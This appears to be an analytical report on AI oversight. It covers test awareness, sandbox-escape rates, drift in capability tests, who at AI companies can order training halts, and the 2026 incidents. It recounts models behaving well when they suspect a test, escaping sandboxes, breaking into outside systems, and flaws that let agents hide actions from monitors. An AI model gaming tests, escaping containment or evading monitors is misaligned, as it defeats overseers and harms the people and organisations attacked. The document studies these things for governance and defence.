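Retesting an old model reveals little about how a newer one behaves when it recognises a test. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and would "generally behave unusually well" after doing so. A company that compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier model that recognised fewer tests would have mistaken some of that good behaviour for an improvement in the model.

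A 2026 series has the same difficulty, with much larger numbers. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The last column comes from cheema and covers a separate set of audits.

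| Model and release in 2026 | Used outside credentials or files | Audits in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 39% | not given |
| Mythos 5.1, early September | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5, late September | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2, November | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 and its public twin, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

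Chance can't explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, though the difference between the last two models is small enough to be chance. If all the models faced the same scenarios under the same conditions, a change in the test can't explain the fall either. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since Mythos 5.2 is better at hacking than Mythos 5.1 and the sandbox was weak. The remaining explanations are better behaviour in general, better behaviour in situations that look like this test, or a mixture of the two.

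The size and timing of the fall in the sandbox rate both count against test awareness as the whole explanation. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never breaks out when it suspects a test, and still breaks out in 39% of scenarios when it doesn't. It would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to bring the overall rate down to 3.1%. If it suspected one in only 43%, the share in the audits, the rate would still be 22%. As for timing, most of the fall had happened by the release of Opus 5.5, while the share in the audits barely moved. When that share did jump, the sandbox rate stayed where it was.

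But the audits used other situations, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test. UK AISI found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in 96% of cases, so 92% is possible. The series is therefore strong evidence that newer Claude models leave this sandbox less often, but weaker evidence that they would behave as well in real work. A company shouldn't conclude from it that the rate of serious incidents has fallen almost thirteenfold.

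Outside evidence supports the high figure at the start of the series. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs from the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. The institute has since sensibly changed that practice, so if later models cause fewer incidents outside the simulated network in its tests, part of the improvement will come from the new setup.

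Running Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 on replays of the same real tasks from inside Anthropic would give more direct evidence. A similar fall there would be good evidence that the model had changed. cheema also distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. High awareness would do little harm to the results if invariance were also high, so a company needs to measure both.

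### What to record

The record for each test has to contain enough information for someone else to repeat the comparison a year later. The example below uses the illustrative model from the start of this section, with a measurement error of half a doubling.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact saved copy of the weights, the tools and the surrounding software | Copy 7, with code and search tools |
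| Test version | Task set, scoring program and test software; for perplexity, the text and tokenizer | Task set 2 |
| Elicitation | Computing budget, number of attempts, and whether the model could refuse | 50 million tokens a task, 10 attempts |
| Raw result | The result before any correction | 20 hours |
| Error range | The interval and how the testers calculated it | 11 to 35 hours (90%) |
| Anchor results | Each anchor's result on the old and new tests | 10 hours, then 8 |
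| Adjusted result | The result on the scale of the original trip level | 25 hours |
| Distance to trip level | How far the adjusted result is above or below it | 4% above 24 hours, so halt |
| Reviewer | Who checked the entry, when, and what they decided | Name, date and reasons |

A model's commercial name isn't precise enough for the first field. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 a month later and also solved a second simulation that no model had solved before. METR's results for Mythos 5.2 likewise come from an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Those results were useful for judging the risk inside the company, but using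 them as a baseline for the next release would overstate what the released model could do.

A company should record two results for each model, one with a fixed token budget to follow the trend and one with full elicitation effort to compare with the trip level. According to Shah, UK AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in experiments, far above the 2.5-million limit in its hacking tests, and recent models benefit most from the extra budget. Tests at a fixed budget could therefore miss a growing share of each new model's ability.

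A model doesn't always score best at its highest effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 had done best on a simulated vending business at "max effort". Two days after publication, the company corrected this to "high effort". Anyone who repeated the test at the setting first listed would have got a lower score and might have attributed the drop to the model.

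The company should also keep the full transcripts behind each raw result. If only the scoring changes, it can rescore the old runs instead of repeating them. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code and keeps its old and new time-horizon series under separate labels, so outsiders can check a revision like the one in January 2026. Each entry should also record which version of the policy was in force, because companies revise their rules as well as their tests.

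### Reviewing the record for slow drift

A reviewer who worked on neither the model nor the test should check each record, and an entry with a missing field shouldn't count as a pass. The company should run several anchors on both tests before replacing an old test with a new one. If the conversion lowers the trip level, the lower value should apply at once. If it raises the level, the company should wait for the reviewer to agree, since a mistake in that direction could let a dangerous model through.

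The reviewer also has to compare each result with the oldest usable one, not just the previous one. Five successive conversions that are each 5% too lenient compound to a trip level 28% too high. Written judgements can drift in the same way. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The assessment stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, although thezvi notes that the newer model's abilities had weakened some of the arguments for that rating. Anthropic presents these arguments as changes from the previous model, and thezvi worries that the company will dismiss each small change in turn.

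A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, can reveal drift too small to notice in any single result. The company retests an anchor at regular intervals, even when nobody has knowingly changed the test. The anchor's result should vary only by chance. The chart adds up small departures in one direction until the total is large enough to notice.

1. Set a reference value and a standard deviation from repeated early tests. In this example they are 10 hours and 1 hour.
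2. After each new test, calculate how many standard deviations the result is below the reference.
3. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up.
4. Add the answer to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Start a review when the total passes 4.

| Test | Anchor result (hours) | Shortfall | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
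| 1 | 9.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.1 |

None of these results is as much as two standard deviations below the reference, so checking each one separately might never raise an alarm. When the total passes 4 at the seventh test, the reviewer looks for a cause, such as a software update that makes some tasks fail. Meanwhile, the company lowers the trip level from 24 hours to roughly 20.7, because the last four results average about 8.6 hours. A second chart should add up results above the reference, since a test that has become easier would cause false halts.

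A similar chart can compare each model version's rate of misbehaviour in tests with the rate that monitors find in real work. If the rate in real work keeps rising relative to the rate in tests, the tests are increasingly understating misbehaviour. The chart will be slow to show a trend, because a company may produce only a handful of major versions a year. It also depends on monitors being equally good at catching misbehaviour in every version.

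The anchor chart can detect a shift much faster. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a stable test produces a false alarm in one direction about once in 340 checks, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. A lasting shift of one standard deviation takes about eight checks to detect. If the checks are monthly, time horizons would grow almost fivefold in those eight months at the latest doubling time. Running the anchor weekly on a fixed subset of tasks would cut the delay to about two months, if the subset were large enough to keep the standard deviation the same.

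## Who inside a company can order a halt

When a test result crosses the trip level, someone still has to stop the training run. This involves four separate powers: declaring that a model has crossed the level, ordering a halt, overruling that order, and allowing work to restart. Company policies tend to treat these as one decision. A safety officer who has only the power to declare can report a dangerous result but cannot stop training.

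Who can start or cancel a halt matters because some people lose more from one than others. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer of 2026, both were preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone with shares in either company had a financial stake in how long the pause lasted. A useful test of any arrangement is therefore whether someone who wouldn't lose from a halt can start one, and whether someone who would gain from continuing can cancel it.

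### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives most of the authority to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member in charge of carrying it out. Internal experts draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the RSO then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what development may follow. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

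The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It seems to let either of them block the report, since the report goes to both for approval and the RSO's duties include approving development decisions. That would be a real check on the chief executive. But Anthropic doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them. The policy also doesn't require work to stop while a report waits for approval, so training might continue even if the RSO refused to sign.

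The board and the trust must both approve the risk report only when a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to continue. In that case, Anthropic has concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. A veto makes sense here because a company in a race can nearly always argue that stopping alone would achieve little. But the chief executive and the RSO approve the report in which the argument appears, so they have a large say in whether its role counts as major. If they judge the risk from Anthropic's models to be low in its own right, the decision stays with them.

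In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. A full outside review is compulsory when a report covers models past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that such information is missing, so the chief executive can't prevent a review by disagreeing. However, the rule applies only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. Its announcement in November was based on expected future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts.

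At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have the least to lose from a halt, but they can't order one. Dario Amodei, the CEO, can let work continue if the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a designee, makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. Leadership can decide without the group, and OpenAI writes that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". When the group finds safeguards inadequate, it is supposed to recommend steps that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

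OpenAI's board has a clearer power to intervene than Anthropic's policy gives Anthropic's board or trust. The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation owns a large stake in the company, so a long halt would also cost the foundation money.

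| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Declare that a model has crossed a level | Chief executive and RSO, advised by internal experts | Safety Advisory Group, though leadership can decide without it |
| Order a halt | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designate; the board can also impose one |
| Overrule a decision | No procedure in the policy | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse leadership |
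| Allow a restart | Chief executive and RSO, plus board and trust if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | Chief executive or a designate, with no separate procedure |

A formal power to overrule may be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not been trying to halt a training run, but any director considering a halt would remember what happened.

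OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also doesn't name the people who decided on the company's 2026 pauses. It reports that OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place, but not who approved the restart. The only clear case of people below the leadership stopping work themselves is the on-call teams, whom OpenAI expects to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert.

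Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal committees such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. A committee's decision depends less on one executive's opinion. But these committees are all part of the company, and the framework doesn't identify a person who can stop a run.

### The case for executive discretion

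There are good reasons to give executives the power to order a halt, starting with how fast they can act. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, OpenAI immediately paused some of its research runs. A committee of outsiders might have needed days just to understand what had happened. Executives also know things a safety officer may not, such as how exposed the company's systems are and what its competitors are about to do.

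Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Someone whose only job was to stop dangerous runs would have little reason to weigh these consequences. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but it isn't obviously wrong.

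The companies can also point to their record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In an exchange with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, he gave examples including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said during OpenAI's pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

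Critics read the record differently. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's examples involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic's choice in several of them. Calvin's own list of Anthropic's choices includes its decision to drop the promise to slow or stop on its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says more generally that nothing assures the public that either company will give itself enough time. The same article lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. If a halt is left to discretion, it depends on the judgment of whoever holds these jobs at the time.

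Even taken at face value, though, the record consists mostly of executives choosing to hold back. That is a good reason to let them order a halt, including one that no rule requires, which Anthropic's policy explicitly allows. But it is hardly a reason to let them cancel a halt that someone else ordered. The argument about rivals does favour continuing, but Anthropic doesn't let the chief executive and the RSO decide alone on that basis.

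### One to stop, several to restart

In Toyota's car factories, by contrast, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord, and the line stops unless a team leader resolves the problem before the car reaches the end of that stage. Toyota accepts many short interruptions because a fault costs more to fix once the car is finished.

An AI company could adapt the idea by letting any one of, say, five people stop a run: the RSO, the head of security, a senior researcher, a trustee or an outside evaluator. The chief executive couldn't cancel the halt. Restarting would require the agreement of several people, most of them with nothing to gain from the launch, and they would have to meet within a day or two. The halt would last until they agreed to lift it, because if it expired automatically, people who wanted to continue the run could just wait.

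The drawback is more needless halts. This table shows roughly how many, using made-up but plausible figures. Each person, independently of the others, recognises a real danger 60% of the time and calls a needless halt in 2% of months.

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a needless halt in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One person, who alone has the power | 60% | 2% |
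| Any one of five | 99% | 10% |
| Three of five | 68% | under 0.01% |
| All five | 8% | almost none |

If any one of five people could stop work, the company would have a little over one needless halt a year. If the restart group cleared each halt in three days, the company would lose three or four days of training annually. If each lasted two weeks, like OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, it would lose about 16. Losing three or four days seems worthwhile to catch nearly every danger instead of three in five. Losing 16 is harder to justify, so the meeting deadline is very important.

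The 99% estimate is too optimistic because the five people would see much the same evidence. If a flawed test hid the danger from all of them one time in five, they could catch at most 80% of dangers, however many people had the power to order a halt. An outside evaluator who runs separate tests would add more protection than a sixth employee reading the same report.

The restart vote has its own error rates. If each of three reviewers would wrongly approve an unsafe restart 20% of the time, requiring all three to approve reduces that chance to 0.8%, again assuming their errors are independent. But if each would also wrongly reject a safe restart 10% of the time, the group would delay 27% of safe restarts. The reviewers would need a way to ask for specific further evidence, so that a rejection led to a better case for restarting instead of a stalemate.

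Another risk is that a rival or a foreign government could compromise one of the five and stop a company's most valuable project. Requiring the person who orders a halt to confirm it face to face would help, as would publishing the reasons for each halt within the company. These precautions are easy enough that the risk doesn't seem to rule out giving each of the five this power.

A harder problem is that people may not use the power. If each of the five recognises a danger 60% of the time but dares to act only half of those times, the chance that at least one of them orders a halt falls from 99% to 83%.

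### Staff who raise concerns

Most of what executives, directors and trustees learn about a model comes from people below them. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The policy has no such provision for reports about the chief executive, though he shares the final decision. The company promises people who report protection from retaliation, and it rules out contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of non-compliance and prompt notice of any confirmed case that involves a material safety risk.

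Anthropic also gives the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, who can notice if the public version leaves out something important. Until July, every employee with ordinary clearance was entitled to the complete report, but now they get one with minimal redactions. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. They can raise concerns through a separate company policy.

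Rules like these are hard to judge until somebody relies on them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

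The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since a researcher with good motives can still disclose something the company needs to protect. Even if it did, colleagues who aren't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Written permission to share defined kinds of information, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would reduce that uncertainty and make real breaches easier to identify.

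### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in Anthropic as a more direct route for information. He acknowledged that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a badge, a company computer, direct access to staff and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees.

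The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

This would be a large change from ordinary practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report using a version with five passages the public didn't see, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is more than evaluators usually get, but METR could still ask only about things it knew to ask about.

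Anthropic and METR announced their arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which should make it much easier for employees to know whether they may raise a concern with METR.

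METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

The companies' worries about secrecy are at least partly justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target, and each additional evaluator gives attackers another way in.

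Giving outside researchers access has already produced findings relevant to a circuit breaker. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system that Anthropic uses for its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A company that relies on such monitors to trigger a halt needs someone whose reputation doesn't depend on them to look for these weaknesses.

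Publication is a slow way to influence a decision. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November and covered models as they stood on 15 July. That 16-week gap was slightly longer than the 3.6 months that time horizons were taking to double. For its formal external reviews, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO will normally have made their decision by then. Embedded staff could warn them much sooner, when a halt is still possible.

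The other difficulty is that outside evaluators may not be independent. Critics quoted by CNA object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may soften its criticism without being asked. METR acknowledged that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), though it stands by its conclusions.

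METR has none of the four powers under its agreement. A modest next step would be to let it declare that a model had crossed a trip level. The halt would then start automatically, and lifting it would require several people. METR would also need some protection against Anthropic replacing it with a more lenient evaluator. The trust already has to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer for formal external reviews, and Anthropic could extend that rule to cover appointing and removing embedded evaluators.

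## Carrying out a halt and deciding when to restart

An evaluator or trustee with the power to order a halt would still need someone else to carry it out. Stopping a single training run that has gone wrong should take minutes. A pause covering many runs, or a whole stage of development, can last weeks, and the company then has to decide what would justify ending it. OpenAI had to do both in 2026, and Anthropic held back training twice.

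### Stopping a single run

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for handling runs in which a model misbehaves. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

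The procedure is right not to require staff to prove that a run is dangerous. If they had to, they would seldom manage it in half an hour, and the run would usually continue. But the first half-hour starts only when the monitor detects something, so the procedure doesn't limit how long a model can misbehave undetected.

People still carry out the halt themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes an automatic pause when nobody resolves the alert in time, but OpenAI itself wrote only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an "end goal". Anthropic has automated a smaller step. Nolan reports that its software blocks actions that look like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts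 a human. A false alarm there ends one task. Stopping a frontier training run by mistake would waste more work, but only hours rather than months of it, because the company can resume from a checkpoint.

The procedure covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it has covered every use of the model with tools since 7 August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output (inference compute). Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of the same inference. The monitoring is therefore a larger and longer commitment than a two-week pause, though it has attracted much less attention.

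The Hugging Face incident shows why a halt needs to be fast. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into OpenAI and Hugging Face systems. OpenAI dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May and the alert that exposed the activity to 19 July, 68 days later. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert.

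Better detection alone wouldn't have fixed this. An OpenAI team had seen some of the behaviour in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what the earlier observations meant. Paging three teams at once makes it less likely that a warning will reach only people who can't act on it.

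OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident. The monitors hadn't been running on the evaluations involved, so wider coverage may matter more than a faster response.

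On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. By then OpenAI had an automatic shutdown, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August procedure, staff would have paused the run about half an hour after the alert. A company that automates the stop therefore still needs to rehearse the shutdown before an emergency and have someone check that the run has ended.

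### The training pauses of 2026

The wider halts differed in what triggered them and how much work they stopped. In every case, the company itself judged whether it was ready to restart.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, summer | Hugging Face incident | This training for the latest models intended for release | Some research under new controls; work on products | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
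| OpenAI, largest planned run | The incident and concerns about coming models | One large reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment; new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical hacking ability | Work on Astra that didn't meet new controls | Work on Astra that did | Different for each task | Meeting the controls |
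| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | Some other training | Several weeks | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | A model's escape on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security testing with AI agents | 11 days | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident; a decision by the company | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

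OpenAI's summer halt began abruptly on 20 July, when it shut down a service that its training runs depended on, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* recounts. The company soon restored a limited way of running code and then reviewed the affected workloads one by one. A significant number were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is sensible because stopping safety research delays the evidence needed to end a halt.

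OpenAI's two-week pause applied to models intended for release. Its *Pacing our model development* stresses that the pause did not cover all research or training, and that it covered no customer-facing products. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was for internal research only, and OpenAI dealt with it separately by quarantining its weights. A circuit breaker limited to models planned for release would not have covered that model.

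Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, including the one in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a UK AISI test. Nolan reports that Anthropic blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but that began in April, so the company can't credit the pause with all of the improvement.

The public learned of Anthropic's pause only at the start of September. On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A reader could easily have assumed from this that training was going ahead as usual, although the statement doesn't contradict a voluntary pause.

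OpenAI announced its September halt on the 25th. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Those incidents may not have been the cause, since TechSpot reports that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September, and the company's count of 11 days also starts on that date. If the halt began then, it had been under way for five days when OpenAI announced it.

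OpenAI was unusually strict with the model itself. It won't resume the model's training and plans a fresh run with alignment improvements, which makes sense when training may have taught the model to misbehave. In the runs behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings in ways they weren't supposed to. Better security can contain such a model, but restarting from the latest checkpoint would preserve what it had learned. A restart condition therefore has to specify whether the company may continue from that checkpoint, must return to an earlier one or must begin again.

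Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That standard is modest because it does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. Finding several unknown weaknesses in 11 days suggests that others remained.

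The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in their own review, found flaws including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified the fixes.

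Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only one of these halts not prompted by an incident or a worrying test result. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who had welcomed the summer pauses but asked for the next one to come "proactively". Amodei used the same word for the delay in November. According to Global News, Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

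Postponing a run is simpler than stopping one, since there is no partly trained model to secure or interrupted work to resume. But it is harder for outsiders to assess, because they can't see whether the run would have been ready in November or how much of the delay came from ordinary scheduling problems.

Anthropic appears to be using the pause for security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for part of the delay. On METR's latest trend, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, so even a complete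 six-week halt would delay less than half a doubling in time horizons.

### Whether a published level triggered any of them

Only the restrictions on Astra followed from a level that a company had published beforehand, and that level was described in words rather than set as a number. OpenAI says its summer pause in reinforcement learning fulfilled a general promise to slow or stop when it can't sufficiently safeguard its systems, but the promise doesn't specify what to measure. In Altman's version, quoted by Axios, OpenAI would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment.

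OpenAI also gave several reasons for acting. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company named both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which thezvi reads as perhaps the main reason. These reasons could all be true, but nobody can apply the same rule to the next model without knowing which would have been enough on its own.

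An incident can be a good trigger if the company defines it in advance. For example, a rule could halt reinforcement learning whenever a model gained unauthorised access to the internet from a closed environment. OpenAI's timeline puts the first such access on 26 May. If this rule had applied to the team that noticed the access in late May, the halt could have begun more than seven weeks before 20 July, and well before any model broke into Hugging Face.

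Whether OpenAI followed its rule on Critical capability depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework itself commits the company to a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is looser and requires models at that level to have sufficient safeguards during development. Forlini describes the policy as a commitment to pause development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards are in place.

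OpenAI acted earlier than the rule required, when it was only possible that Astra was Critical. The halt was partial, because OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met the new controls.

OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by 7 August, so the rule no longer required a full halt. But on 18 August it said it had defined the stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, and it was still putting them into practice. If they were incomplete on 7 August, then under the strict reading OpenAI would have had to stop all development of Astra until they were ready. Its actions fit the looser summary well, but they fit the strict wording only if one accepts the company's own judgement about when its safeguards were sufficiently specified.

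The rule may also have needed to apply earlier. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in July, AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. The experts' reading is plausible because the threshold covers novel attacks on hardened targets by a model given a high-level goal. But a break-in at one outside company doesn't prove that a model could defeat "many" such systems. A rule that treated a model as Critical when there was doubt, as OpenAI did with Astra, would at least have required an immediate assessment of the research model.

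### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

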